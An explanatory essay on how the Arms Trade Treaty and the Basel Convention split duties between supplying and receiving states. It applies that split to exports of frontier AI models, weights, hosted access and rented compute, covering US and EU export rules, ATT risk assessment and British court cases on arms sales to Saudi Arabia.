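# Exporter and importer state duties in the Arms Trade Treaty and the Basel Convention as models for AI

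## How treaties divide duties between supplying and receiving states

The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) and the Basel Convention each give one set of duties to the state that a shipment leaves and another to the state where it arrives. The ATT, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 2013, covers conventional weapons. It places most duties on the exporting government, which must judge the risk of misuse before it licenses a sale. The Basel Convention dates from 1989 and covers hazardous waste. It prohibits any shipment until the receiving government has agreed in writing. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar question about what supplying and receiving states should each have to do, because companies in a few countries build it and people in almost every country use it.

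### Harm that appears abroad

Within one country, people harmed by a factory's pollution can press the government that licenses the factory. When dangerous goods cross a border, the exporting and importing governments can each plausibly regard the problem as the other's. The exporting government has legal power over the seller, but the people at risk are foreigners, and the sale brings in income or rids the country of something unwanted. The importing government answers to the people at risk, but it has no power over the seller, often cannot tell what is in the cargo, and may want the money or the goods.

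In the 1980s, differences in disposal costs created a strong incentive to export hazardous waste. Krueger (1996), in *Regulating Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*, puts the cost of disposal in the late 1980s at $2.50 to $50 a ton in Africa and $100 to $2,000 a ton in industrialised countries. The difference arose because rich countries had tightened their environmental rules. Cox (2010), in *The Trafigura Case and the System of Prior Informed Consent*, reproduces figures showing that the price of incinerating a tonne of sludge in the United States rose from $50 to $2,600 between the 1970s and the early 1990s.

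Some receiving governments were willing to take the waste. Guinea-Bissau agreed to accept more than 15 million tons of toxic waste for $600 million, or about $40 a ton. Asked why, its trade and tourism minister said, "We need money." The government later dropped the plan. Montgomery, in *Sustainable Development or Environmental Imperialism*, attributes this to political pressure, much of it from overseas, rather than to a finding that the risks outweighed the benefits. African governments recognized that both sides were at fault. The Organization of African Unity's 1988 resolution, *Dumping of Nuclear and Industrial Wastes in Africa*, declared dumping "a crime against Africa and the African people" and called on African states that had signed dumping deals to end them.

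The temptation is different with weapons because the importing government usually wants the goods and pays for them. Woolcott, the Australian diplomat who presided over the final negotiations, writes in *Arms Trade Treaty* that exporting states wanted common standards, a level playing field for their defence industries and no excessive paperwork. Importing states wanted a clearer right to choose the weapons they needed for self-defence. Neither set of aims by itself protects civilians from their own government when it is the one buying the weapons.

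### Four kinds of duty

The mildest duty a treaty can put on the sender is notification, which means the exporter tells the importing government what is coming and may then ship without waiting for a reply. A stronger duty requires the exporting state to assess the risk and refuse the sale if the risk is too high. The exporting state is well placed to do this because it can withhold a licence, but it has to turn away business to protect people who do not vote in its elections.

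Duties on the receiving state require it to license importers, check what arrives, store or dispose of it safely and stop it from passing to someone else. These controls operate close to where the harm would occur, but they require inspectors, laboratories and honest officials, and the states most at risk may have too few of them.

The receiving state can instead hold a veto. Under prior informed consent, a shipment may not start until the receiving state knows what is being shipped and has agreed to it. Both governments must act, and Krueger judges this the most complex option the Basel negotiators considered, because officials must evaluate every proposed shipment and track it to final disposal.

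A ban is the simplest rule to administer because nobody has to grade risks, process applications or decide whether to allow a transfer. Critics of a waste ban expected it to drive the trade underground and leave governments with a policing problem. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which hosted the Basel talks, objected that a total ban would also stop waste from going to a country better equipped to destroy it.

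Whether a treaty should rely on the importer's consent or the exporter's judgement depends a good deal on whether the receiving government represents the people who would be hurt. A veto helps a government that wants to keep something out and lacks only the information or legal standing to do so. It does very little when the government is the buyer, because a ministry that has ordered rifles has already consented to them. This is probably the best short explanation of why the Basel Convention relies on the importer's consent and the Arms Trade Treaty relies on the exporter's judgement.

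### The Basel Convention

The Basel Convention grew out of a series of dumping scandals. In 1986 the cargo ship Khian Sea left the United States with 14,000 tons of incinerator ash that contained lead and cadmium. Basel Action Network's *A Chronology of the Basel Ban*, a campaign group's history, describes how Greenpeace warned the ports along the ship's route and one after another turned it away. The crew dumped 4,000 tons in Haiti in January 1988 and the rest in the Atlantic and Indian oceans that November, according to Chasek's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (2023). Also in 1988, drums of Italian chemical waste were found in Koko, a small Nigerian port, on land that a farmer had rented out for $100 a month, ostensibly for storing fertiliser. The drums held asbestos fibres and PCBs, a family of toxic industrial compounds. Nigeria recalled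 its ambassador from Rome and seized an Italian freighter to make Italy take the drums back.

UNEP had opened treaty negotiations in 1987, and the scandals turned them into a dispute between rich and poor countries. Developing countries, backed by Greenpeace, demanded a worldwide ban. Industrialised countries preferred simple notification, which would have allowed the continuation of a trade in recoverable waste worth some $16 billion in 1989. The compromise was prior informed consent. Industrialised states were conceding less than it may have seemed, because the United States had required written consent from the importing country in a 1984 amendment to its waste law, and the OECD had recommended the same in 1986.

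Few were pleased with the Basel Convention when it was adopted in March 1989. In *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*, Kummer Peiry, the treaty's executive secretary, recalls that the African states surprised others at the adoption ceremony by declining to sign a text they thought too weak. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Japan also held back, because they thought it too strong. She adds that the great majority of international waste shipments at the time were between industrialised countries, a fact the public debate mostly ignored.

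The Basel Convention took effect in 1992. It covers wastes that count as hazardous because of their origin, composition or properties, as well as household waste and incinerator ash. Its core duty is prior informed consent. It also requires environmentally sound management, which means taking all practicable steps to protect health and the environment from the waste. A later amendment, which took effect in 2019, introduced a narrower ban than developing countries had wanted, covering exports from richer to poorer states.

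### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty began with campaigners and took sixteen years. In 1997 Óscar Arias, a former president of Costa Rica, and other winners of the Nobel Peace Prize published a code of conduct under which a country could buy arms only if it promoted democracy, protected human rights and was open about its military spending. The main complaint, according to Small Arms Survey's *Breaking New Ground* (2014), was that failing any one criterion would in effect have put a state under embargo. Under later drafts, each sale would be judged separately, by standards drawn from states' existing obligations. This moved the burden from the buyer's general record to the seller's decision about a particular shipment.

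Amnesty International, Oxfam and a network of groups working on small arms launched the Control Arms campaign in 2003. Britain endorsed the idea of a treaty the next year, and in 2006 seven governments brought a first resolution to the General Assembly. Many states had been struck that international law regulated the trade in bananas more tightly than the trade in guns. The United States cast the only vote against the resolution, but changed its position under President Obama on the condition that negotiators work by consensus. That condition nearly prevented a treaty. A conference in July 2012 ended without a text after the United States and others withheld their agreement, and Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the next attempt in March 2013. Supporters then took the same text to the General Assembly, which needed only a majority, and it passed on 2 April 2013 by 154 votes to 3, with 23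 abstentions. Abramson (2013) reported in *UN General Assembly Adopts Arms Trade Treaty In Overwhelming Vote* that China, Russia and India were among the abstainers.

The Arms Trade Treaty took effect in December 2014. It applies to tanks and other armoured vehicles, heavy artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles, and small arms and light weapons, and some of its rules also cover ammunition and components. The core duty falls on the exporting state, which must assess whether the weapons could be used to commit or facilitate serious violations of human rights or the laws of war, among other harms. It must refuse the export if it finds an "overriding risk" of these harms, a term the treaty does not define. All states involved in a transfer must also act to prevent diversion, which is the movement of weapons to an unauthorised user or use.

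How much the Arms Trade Treaty binds states is debatable. The chief American negotiator, Thomas Countryman, praised its balance between exporting and importing states, and said he believed the United States would not have to change any law, policy or procedure. Small Arms Survey counted few unqualified obligations in the text, partly because some exporters wanted to promise no more than they were already doing, and partly because small states that export nothing did not want to pay for elaborate control systems.

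### Frontier AI and the states that host it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, such as those behind Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Developers train the model on very large amounts of text, computer code and images rather than writing rules for what it can do. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model produces useful output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and the same model may draft a contract, write software or look for a way into a company's network.

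Most users have hosted access, meaning they send requests over the internet to a model on the provider's servers and never hold the weights. A developer can also transfer a copy of the weights, or publish them for anyone to download (an open-weight release). With remote compute access, a customer rents chips in a foreign data centre to run its own model.

Few countries can supply the most advanced AI models or the computing power behind them. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that, when OpenAI's GPT-5 led the field, only seven countries had a model among the best 200: the United States, China, France, South Korea, Britain, Canada and Israel. The United States and China together hosted 86% of the world's data-centre capacity. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts their share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about 90%. It divides the world into "producer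 states", in practice those two, and "dependent states", which are all the others to some degree. AI use is much more widely spread. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of the year. The United Arab Emirates, which is not one of the seven, had the highest rate at 70.1%, compared with 31.3% in the United States.

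The lead is short, however. Microsoft put China less than six months behind the United States, and Israel, the last of the seven, eleven months behind. A duty that binds only the current leading suppliers could fail to cover states that catch up later.

For AI, the counterpart of an exporting state is the supplier state, which has jurisdiction over the company that provides the model, service or computing power abroad. The recipient state is where someone receives or uses it. Their powers are as unequal as those of exporting and importing states in the arms and waste trades. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not separate foreign users from domestic ones at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide. No recipient state could have given that order or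 reversed it. But only the recipient state has police, courts and regulators where the users are.

AI differs from both older trades because the harm may fall outside the recipient state. In November 2025 the American developer Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group, which it identified as Chinese, had used its coding agent to spy on roughly thirty organisations that had no part in the transaction. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, so a government may fear losing the supply more than receiving it. Waste importers never had that worry, and in this respect AI looks more like arms than like waste.

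### When a duty fits

A duty from either treaty fits AI if officials can identify what is being transferred, the state with the duty can learn of the transfer beforehand and affect the outcome, and both sides have reason to comply.

The waste shipped to Koko, Nigeria, was not identified as waste because the shippers had labelled it as building material. Warships and tanks are harder to disguise, which is one reason an arms treaty can rely on a list of weapon categories. A similar treaty for AI would depend on whether a regulator can specify which model or service a rule covers and still recognise it after a customer has modified it.

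Whether anyone can examine a transfer before it is complete depends mostly on how long it takes. The waste ship Khian Sea was at sea for about two years, so campaigners had time to warn one port after another. A hosted model can answer a request from another country in seconds, so a government could realistically examine the customer or the contract beforehand, but hardly the individual request.

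The power to affect the outcome can shift during a transfer. An exporting state can refuse to license a shipment of rifles, but once they are in a foreign depot, their security depends on whoever guards it. A receiving state may have the legal right to refuse hazardous waste but no laboratory that can test it. With AI, a provider's control after the transfer depends largely on whether it keeps the model on its own servers, where it can still cut off a user, or has released the weights.

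States may comply out of self-interest or under pressure. Arms exporters had some interest in rules that would also bind their competitors, and Guinea-Bissau gave up $600 million because other governments pressed it to. But if a duty burdens one side heavily and gives it nothing in return, compliance will depend on constant outside pressure. Where that pressure was missing in the 1980s, exporters sent waste to Africa for disposal at a small fraction of the price at home.

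## What counts as exporting an AI model or service

The Arms Trade Treaty and the Basel Convention regulate physical objects, which a customs officer can in principle stop and inspect. AI can reach a foreign user without any object crossing the border. Whether a supplier state has exported anything therefore depends on how the user gets the AI and how the law defines an export.

### Four routes across a border

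Suppose a developer in State A sells a bank in State B access to its model over the internet. The developer also licenses a copy of the weights to a cloud company in State B, which runs the model in its own data centre. The cloud company has a customer in State C. The developer has no contract with this customer and may not know it exists.

The bank has hosted access, while the cloud company holds a copy of the weights. If the customer in C uses the licensed model, it also has hosted access, but from servers in B. If it instead rents the cloud company's chips to train or run its own model, it has remote compute access, and the developer in A is not involved. If the developer published the weights, the bank, the cloud company and the customer could all download them without a contract. State B is a recipient state in its dealings with A and a supplier state in its dealings with C.

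The routes differ in what a government could observe and in how long anyone has to intervene.

| Route | What crosses the border | Who can see it | Can anyone stop it midway? | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights sent to a named recipient | A file | The developer and the recipient | Only until the recipient has a usable copy | Not reliably, because copies look alike and cost nothing to make |
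| Hosted access | Requests one way, answers the other | The provider | Yes, the provider can close an account at any time | Future use, yes; answers already given, no |
| Remote compute access | Code and data go in; results come out, sometimes including a trained model | The data-centre operator sees who rents how much, but often not what they run | Yes, and a large training run leaves weeks to do it | Future use, yes; results already downloaded, no |
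| Open-weight release | A file, to anyone who wants it | Everyone sees the publication; nobody sees all the users | Only before publication | No |

Model weights are easy to describe in a licence but very hard to recover. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, warned in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that thieves could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly. If the cloud company's licence ends, it can delete its copy, but it cannot prove that no other copy exists, whereas an army that returns rifles no longer has them.

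With hosted access, the provider can see every request, but neither government sees much unless the provider reports to it, because traffic between the bank and the developer is normally encrypted. Closing the bank's account does not erase what the bank has already learned. That matters little if the bank received a contract summary, but a good deal if it received a working method of breaking into a computer network.

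Remote compute access can lead to a transfer of weights. A customer in country C that trains a model on chips in country B may download the weights when training ends. The chip operator's best chance to intervene is during training, because training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for a long time. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips and is harder to distinguish from ordinary business.

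*The Open-Weight Paradox*, a 2026 paper on restricting open-weight models, compares published weights to encryption software, which spread as files, and contrasts both with centrifuges. It concludes that governments should regulate the hardware, which inspectors can physically check. The comparison is fair for weights that anyone can download, but it is a poor guide to hosted access, because the provider has more control over the customer after the sale than a centrifuge manufacturer does.

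### Weights under US export law

The American definition of an export, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), covers any shipment or transmission out of the country, by any means. A developer that uploads controlled weights to a server in B has exported them, just as if it had flown a disk there. The Bureau's *§ 734.14 Reexport* extends American controls to shipments and transmissions from one foreign country to another. If State A were the United States, the cloud company in B might need American permission to send the weights on to C. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, that onward transfer would be B's export, and B would have to assess it.

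Under the US deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States also counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release can be a conversation, a written exchange or an inspection that reveals the technology. If weights were controlled technology, a developer might need a licence before letting a French engineer in its California office examine them.

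*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a legal analysis of the June 2026 order to Anthropic, points out that for hosted models, a control on weights alone would not apply to ordinary foreign users, who never receive the weights, but would apply to the developer's own foreign employees, including researchers who might be needed to make the model safer.

The US control list had no entry for frontier model weights until January 2025, when BIS created Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, and Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) notes that BIS would presume denial of every application. An exception allowed some transfers without a licence to companies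 based and headquartered in 18 listed partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. So the cloud company's chances of getting the weights would have depended largely on whether B was on that list and whether the company had a parent elsewhere.

The control also applied to some weights that had never been in the United States. The law firm King & Spalding explains that it covered models trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology or equipment. The US government, as well as a developer's own government, could therefore have controlled the exports of a developer in a third country.

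BIS deliberately did not control hosted access. It reasoned that if the weights and the largest clusters of chips stayed in secure places, the rest of the world could still use even the most advanced models through apps and programming interfaces. It also exempted open-weight models, in line with what it called its general practice. A developer would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to a known cloud company under contract, but not to publish them for everyone, including the governments that the rule was meant to keep them from. The exemption did little harm as long as the best open models were well behind the closed ones, but it left a gap in managing risk because a supplier that publishes its weights does not know who receives them.

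There is no evidence on how well 4E091 would have worked. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and that month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that nobody ever enforced the rule and formally rescinds it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 4E091 among the deleted provisions, effective 19 November 2026.

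### Hosted software and rented chips under US law

BIS has traditionally held that a foreigner who uses software on an American server has not received an export. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces this view to three advisory opinions. In 2009 BIS concluded that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter when a customer uses it to produce controlled data and sends the data abroad. In 2011 it added that the cloud company needs no deemed-export licences for foreign technicians who can reach such data on its network. In 2014, in the opinion closest to hosted AI, BIS found no export of software where customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it.

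BIS wrote these opinions in response to particular companies' questions and never meant them as a complete code for cloud computing. But they allowed the online software industry to grow without treating every foreign login as a possible export. Under the 2014 reasoning, the bank in B has not imported any software.

A 2016 rule on encryption is more useful for transfers of weights. If a company encrypts unclassified technology or source code end to end to an approved standard, sending it abroad is not an export, provided the company does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo. The export happens when someone abroad receives the key or other means of access. Under the same rule for weights, the transfer would happen when the recipient became able to use the file. The developer could deliver an encrypted copy to the cloud company in advance and hold back the key until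 State A had finished its assessment.

Rozenshtein considers two ways the existing rules might still cover hosted access. One is to treat some of the model's answers as exports, because the American definition of technology includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that explained how to build controlled hacking software might then count. This reading is legally arguable but would be hard to administer, since nobody can classify an answer before the model produces it. The other is to treat any foreign use of the model as an export, but he thinks it is far from clear that the regulations permit this.

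Congress has tried to settle the point with the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would let BIS require licences when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Its sponsors were mainly concerned about Chinese companies that rent advanced chips they are not allowed to buy, but its wording is broader. Latham & Watkins think it could cover many kinds of item, and a model stored on an American server would seem to be one of them. BIS would still have to write rules on which items, users and uses to cover before any licence was required under the bill.

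The House passed an earlier version of the bill in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. In December 2025, four senators from both parties introduced a companion to the current version, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The House passed its current version on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The House bill was still with the Senate Banking Committee in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*.

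Renting out computing power is still not an export in itself. Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* attributes this position to BIS at the time of the House vote. The agency has instead regulated rentals indirectly, through things that do count as exports. Under the 2025 rule, cloud providers were to treat it as a warning sign if certain foreign-owned customers wanted help training a model above the 4E091 threshold. The November 2026 rule sets conditions on chips sent to data centres that serve companies from China and other embargoed countries.

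### The European Union's approach

The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use items (goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses) defines electronic export more broadly. The definition covers both sending listed software or technology outside the EU electronically and making it available in electronic form to people outside. If State A were an EU member and the weights were on the control list, the developer could export them by putting them on a server from which the cloud company could download them. It is less clear whether the definition covers the bank's access, because the bank can use the model but cannot obtain a copy.

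The regulation also has separate rules for technical assistance, which includes advice, training and passing on working knowledge, including by electronic means. These rules resemble the American deemed-export rule in that they cover help given to foreign residents who are temporarily in the EU. But a provider generally needs a licence only if the authorities have told it that the assistance concerns listed items intended for certain uses, such as weapons of mass destruction or military use in an embargoed country. A provider that knows of such a use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

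This second category may fit hosted AI better. A model that tells an engineer in B how to repair a controlled machine does much the same thing as a consultant on the telephone, whether or not any software has moved. But the regulation was written for people who know what advice they are giving, and an AI provider may have millions of customers and no employee who has read any of the answers.

### What the two treaties cover

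*The Arms Trade Treaty* (United Nations, 2013) lists eight categories of weapons, from battle tanks to small arms and light weapons. Its export rules also cover parts, but only those exported in a form that makes it possible to assemble one of the listed weapons. Neither the list nor the rule on parts mentions software or services.

The Arms Trade Treaty uses "transfer" for export, import, transit, trans-shipment (moving cargo from one vessel or vehicle to another on the way) and brokering, but defines none of the five. It excludes weapons that a state moves abroad for its own use and still owns, such as tanks sent to its troops in another country. A similar exclusion would be unwise for AI. The US Bureau of Industry and Security expected American developers to store models in foreign data centres to serve customers there. Weights on those servers are exposed to thieves and to the host government,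 whoever owns them.

Each party to the Arms Trade Treaty must keep a national control list. It may list more than the treaty requires, but the minimum is fixed. For the first seven categories, national definitions must cover at least what the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a voluntary record of weapons sales, covered when the treaty took effect in December 2014. Other UN documents set a similar minimum for small arms. Fixing the minimum does limited damage for conventional arms, because a 2014 description of a tank still fits tanks today. A list of AI models fixed in 2014 would omit the models that now cause concern.

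The United Nations' *Basel Convention* has a more flexible test. Waste is hazardous if it belongs to a category in Annex I, unless it has none of the dangerous properties in Annex III, such as being explosive or toxic. Annex II adds household waste and a few other kinds that need consent but aren't classed as hazardous. A country can also add wastes on its own, because the treaty's controls apply to a shipment if the waste is hazardous under the law of the exporting, importing or transit state. Governments report their national definitions to the secretariat, which passes them on to all the other governments, and each government must make them available to its exporters.

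When only the importing state considers a waste hazardous, the importer and its government take over the exporting side's duties to notify and to wait for consent. Without this rule, every exporter would have to follow the strictest definition adopted anywhere. The equivalent for State B would be a right to declare that, say, AI for credit scoring needs its consent, and a duty to make its own banks apply for that consent.

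Both treaties would still miss most of what happens between A, B and C. Basel defines wastes as "substances or objects" and a transboundary movement as one between areas of land, sea or airspace under different states' jurisdiction. A disk of weights is an object, but a file sent over a cable hardly is, and the bank's subscription certainly is not. An AI agreement could borrow the structure of either list, but it would need its own definition of a transfer.

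### What an AI list would name

The simplest list would name particular models. Exporters and officials would know exactly what it covered, but it would be out of date at the next release. The cloud company in B could also retrain the licensed weights on its own data and call the result something else. The list would therefore have to include modified versions and be revised several times a year.

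A training-compute threshold, as in 4E091, covers models that do not exist yet, and developers can calculate the figure before release. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) attributes the popularity of such thresholds to this ease of measurement, but objects that the 2025 rule singled out models by their training compute instead of their demonstrated uses and effects. As budgets grow, a fixed threshold also catches ordinary commercial models, while better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute than the threshold.

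The 2025 rule also capped how much computing power certain approved companies could install in any one country. BIS set the cap about a year behind what it thought the most advanced models would need. It expected that need to grow so quickly that the cap had to rise eightfold between the first quarter of 2025 and 2027 to stay about a year behind.

A list could instead name a level of capability, such as the ability to break into a company network without human help. This is closer to what governments fear, and it would apply to small models as well as large ones. But someone has to run the tests, and the results change quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government finding that, in eighteen months, the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. A threshold set at the halfway mark would have gone from covering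 no public models to covering the leading ones in that time.

They also describe a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model announced in July 2026. On a simulated network that takes 32 steps to penetrate, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the comparison shows what someone holding the weights could do, whereas the bank in B would have been using a more restricted product. The same model might therefore belong on a capability list as a file but not as a hosted service, so the list would have to specify the route as well.

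Uses change more slowly than models do. Help with making a biological weapon, for example, will be worth controlling however AI develops. But a general-purpose model has no particular use when it crosses the border. The cloud company in B can promise to serve only hospitals, but State A will find out later, if at all, whether it kept that promise. The Basel Convention has a similar problem, because whether an object is waste depends partly on what its owner intends to do with it, and the shippers at Koko declared a different purpose.

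Basel's combination of categories and properties looks like the most promising pattern. The list could include every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, unless tests showed that it had none of a set of dangerous capabilities. Officials could use the compute threshold to decide which models to look at, and developers would have a reason to submit to the tests because they want the exemption. Small models with dangerous capabilities would not be covered unless a government added them under its own law, as Basel allows. The threshold and the tests would probably need revising every year, but the parties to the Basel Convention normally meet only every two years.

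## The exporting state's risk assessment under the Arms Trade Treaty

Once a weapon is on a national control list, the exporting government must decide whether to license each proposed sale. Articles 6 and 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty govern that decision. Article 6 lists the transfers a government may never authorise. If Article 6 does not prohibit an export, Article 7 requires the government to assess how the buyer might use the weapons.

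Suppose a company applies to export 2,000 rifles to a foreign interior ministry, which wants them for its border guard. Two years earlier, a different police unit under the same ministry shot at protesters.

### Transfers a state may not authorise

The licensing official starts with Article 6, which prohibits a government from authorising a transfer that would violate a Security Council arms embargo or its own obligations under other treaties. For example, a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions cannot approve a sale of cluster bombs. Neither rule prevents the sale of ordinary rifles to a country that is not under embargo.

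The last prohibition applies if the government knows, when it authorises the transfer, that the buyer would use the arms in genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. States disagree about what counts as knowing. Vestner (2019), in *Prohibitions and Export Assessment*, a study for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes a narrow reading, which requires that the government actually know the crimes will happen, and a wider one, which also covers a government that should have known. The narrow reading is weak because a ministry that doesn't investigate its customers will seldom know anything about them. Vestner suggests that the parties could agree that Article 6 implies a duty to look for the relevant information.

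The ambiguity comes partly from the negotiations. An early draft prohibited only transfers made "for the purpose of facilitating" the crimes, which would have covered almost no one except willing accomplices. Lustgarten (2015) explains in *The Arms Trade Treaty* that delegates then argued about whether to require intent or knowledge, but did not consider what knowledge would mean. He thinks a test of "reasonable likelihood" would have been more rigorous, because officials would have had to study the situations in which the buyer was likely to use the weapons.

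Actual knowledge is a very demanding test. In July 2024 British export officials changed their assessment of Israel and concluded that it was not committed to complying with international humanitarian law (the laws of war) in Gaza. But they found that this did not give them actual knowledge that Israel would use British exports in war crimes. Males and Steyn (2025) describe both findings in *The King (on the application of Al-Haq)*, a High Court judgment on those exports.

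In the rifle example, the exporting government knows that one police unit has a bad record. It does not know that the border guard would use these rifles in a crime against humanity, and it would be hard to argue from this evidence that it should know. The government therefore goes on to assess the application under Article 7.

### The export assessment

Article 7 requires the exporting government to assess, before it authorises the export, whether the weapons would contribute to peace and security or undermine it. It must also assess whether anyone could use them to commit or facilitate:

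- a serious violation of international humanitarian law;
- a serious violation of international human rights law;
- an offence under the terrorism conventions it has joined;
- an offence under the conventions on transnational organised crime it has joined.

When an exporting state assesses a proposed arms export under the Arms Trade Treaty, it must take into account the risk of serious gender-based violence and serious violence against women and children. The assessment must be objective and must not discriminate between buyers.

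The word "facilitate" extends the exporting state's assessment to weapons that would make a violation easier, even if they were not used to commit it. Vestner gives the example of soldiers who use small arms to round people up and then torture them. The national rules he studied mostly covered only weapons that the buyer would use to commit a violation.

The exporting government must consider information from the importing state, which has a duty under Article 8 to help on request. In the example, officials could ask where the border guard will store the rifles and whether anyone was prosecuted for the shooting. But the interior ministry wants the sale to go through, so officials also need sources independent of the ministry. The European Union's guidance for licensing officials recommends consulting embassies, UN bodies, the Red Cross, local human rights groups and international campaign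 organisations.

The exporter must then consider whether any measures could reduce the risk, such as a programme designed jointly with the importer. The exporter might deliver the rifles in batches, inspect the armoury between deliveries and train the border guard in the use of force. Vestner found that most governments do much less. They commonly require an end-user certificate, in which the buyer states who will use the weapons, but only a few check on the weapons after delivery. They rarely offer training in humanitarian law, because they lack the resources.

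### What makes a risk "overriding"

The exporting government must refuse the licence if an "overriding risk" of any of the listed harms remains after mitigation. "Overriding risk" is the most disputed term in the two articles.

Read literally, "overriding" means that the government must refuse the sale if the possible harm outweighs the contribution to peace and security, and may approve it otherwise. Switzerland has said that it understands the term to mean that the harm is more likely than not. New Zealand refuses if there is a "substantial" risk, however useful the weapons might be. The French text uses "preponderant", which could refer to either weight or probability, so it does not settle the matter.

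Suppose officials in the example conclude that, even with inspections and training, there is a one-in-four chance that the ministry will use the border guard and its new rifles against protesters. The sale can go ahead under the Swiss reading but probably not under New Zealand's, because most people would call a one-in-four chance of border guards shooting at a crowd substantial. Under the literal reading, the answer depends on how much the exporter values a well-armed border guard, so two governments with the same evidence could reach opposite decisions in good faith.

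The literal reading also gives exporters a lot of discretion because international law does not define "peace and security". Vestner notes that a government can count its own national security as part of it. Governments can also present almost any large arms sale as stabilising. Lustgarten points out that the United States has justified sales to Israel, Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and India by citing the threat from a rival, and that Russia and other suppliers have usually given the same reason for arming the other side.

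Many exporting governments say they use a fixed threshold and refuse exports whenever there is a "clear", "high" or "substantial" risk, but their own rules are less consistent. The EU Common Position, a 2008 agreement on arms exports that binds EU members, requires refusal if there is a clear risk of serious violations of humanitarian law. For terrorism and organised crime, governments need only take the buyer's record into account. Vestner argues that if "overriding" is a fixed threshold, it must apply to every harm in Article 7, and that rules of this kind therefore fall short of the treaty.

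Governments also consider benefits that Article 7 does not mention. Most of the laws and policies in Vestner's sample let officials consider the effect on the national arms industry, and he thinks all exporters probably give some weight to commercial interests. He did not learn from his interviews and questionnaires how officials balance these interests against the risks in practice.

### When the facts change

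A licence can last for years, and the buyer's conduct may change. Under Article 7(7), an exporting state that learns relevant new information after granting a licence "is encouraged to reassess the authorization", after consulting the importing state if appropriate. If the interior ministry moved its border guard to the capital before a disputed election, the exporting government could reconsider the remaining deliveries, but Article 7(7) would not oblige it to do so.

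Reassessment matters most for open-ended licences. In 2016 the Netherlands issued a general licence for parts of the F-35, an American-designed fighter aircraft. The licence had no expiry date and required no separate approval for each delivery. If a government never reassesses such a licence, its only risk assessment may date from years before the war in which the buyer uses the parts.

### British arms for the war in Yemen

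Courts in Britain and the Netherlands have reviewed several export decisions, though often under laws other than the treaty. The first major case concerned Saudi Arabia, which has led a bombing campaign in Yemen since March 2015. Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), a British pressure group, challenged the British government's decision to keep licensing the export of weapons that Saudi forces might use there.

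Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT) based its challenge on British export law and the EU Common Position, not the Arms Trade Treaty. Under the Export Control Act 2002, ministers had issued licensing criteria based on the Common Position. These criteria required them to refuse a licence if there was a clear risk that the buyer might use the equipment in a serious violation of humanitarian law. CAAT lost in the High Court in 2017 but won in the Court of Appeal in June 2019.

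The Ministry of Defence kept a database of alleged incidents in Yemen, the Tracker, and the appeal judges accepted that its analysis was generally rigorous. An early version had a box for whether each incident had breached humanitarian law, but officials never answered the question, and later versions left it out. Etherton, Irwin and Singh (2019), in *Campaign Against Arms Trade, R (On the Application Of)*, held that it was irrational, and therefore unlawful, to judge the future risk without trying to establish whether there had been a pattern of violations.

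Ministers had relied on Saudi assurances and British training for Saudi forces as grounds for expecting better conduct. The judges' central point was that ministers could not know whether the assurances and training were having any effect unless officials assessed whether violations were continuing. The government objected that it was not a court and could not rule on every airstrike. The judges agreed that some incidents would remain unclear, but thought officials could have reached a view on many others, including most of the prominent ones.

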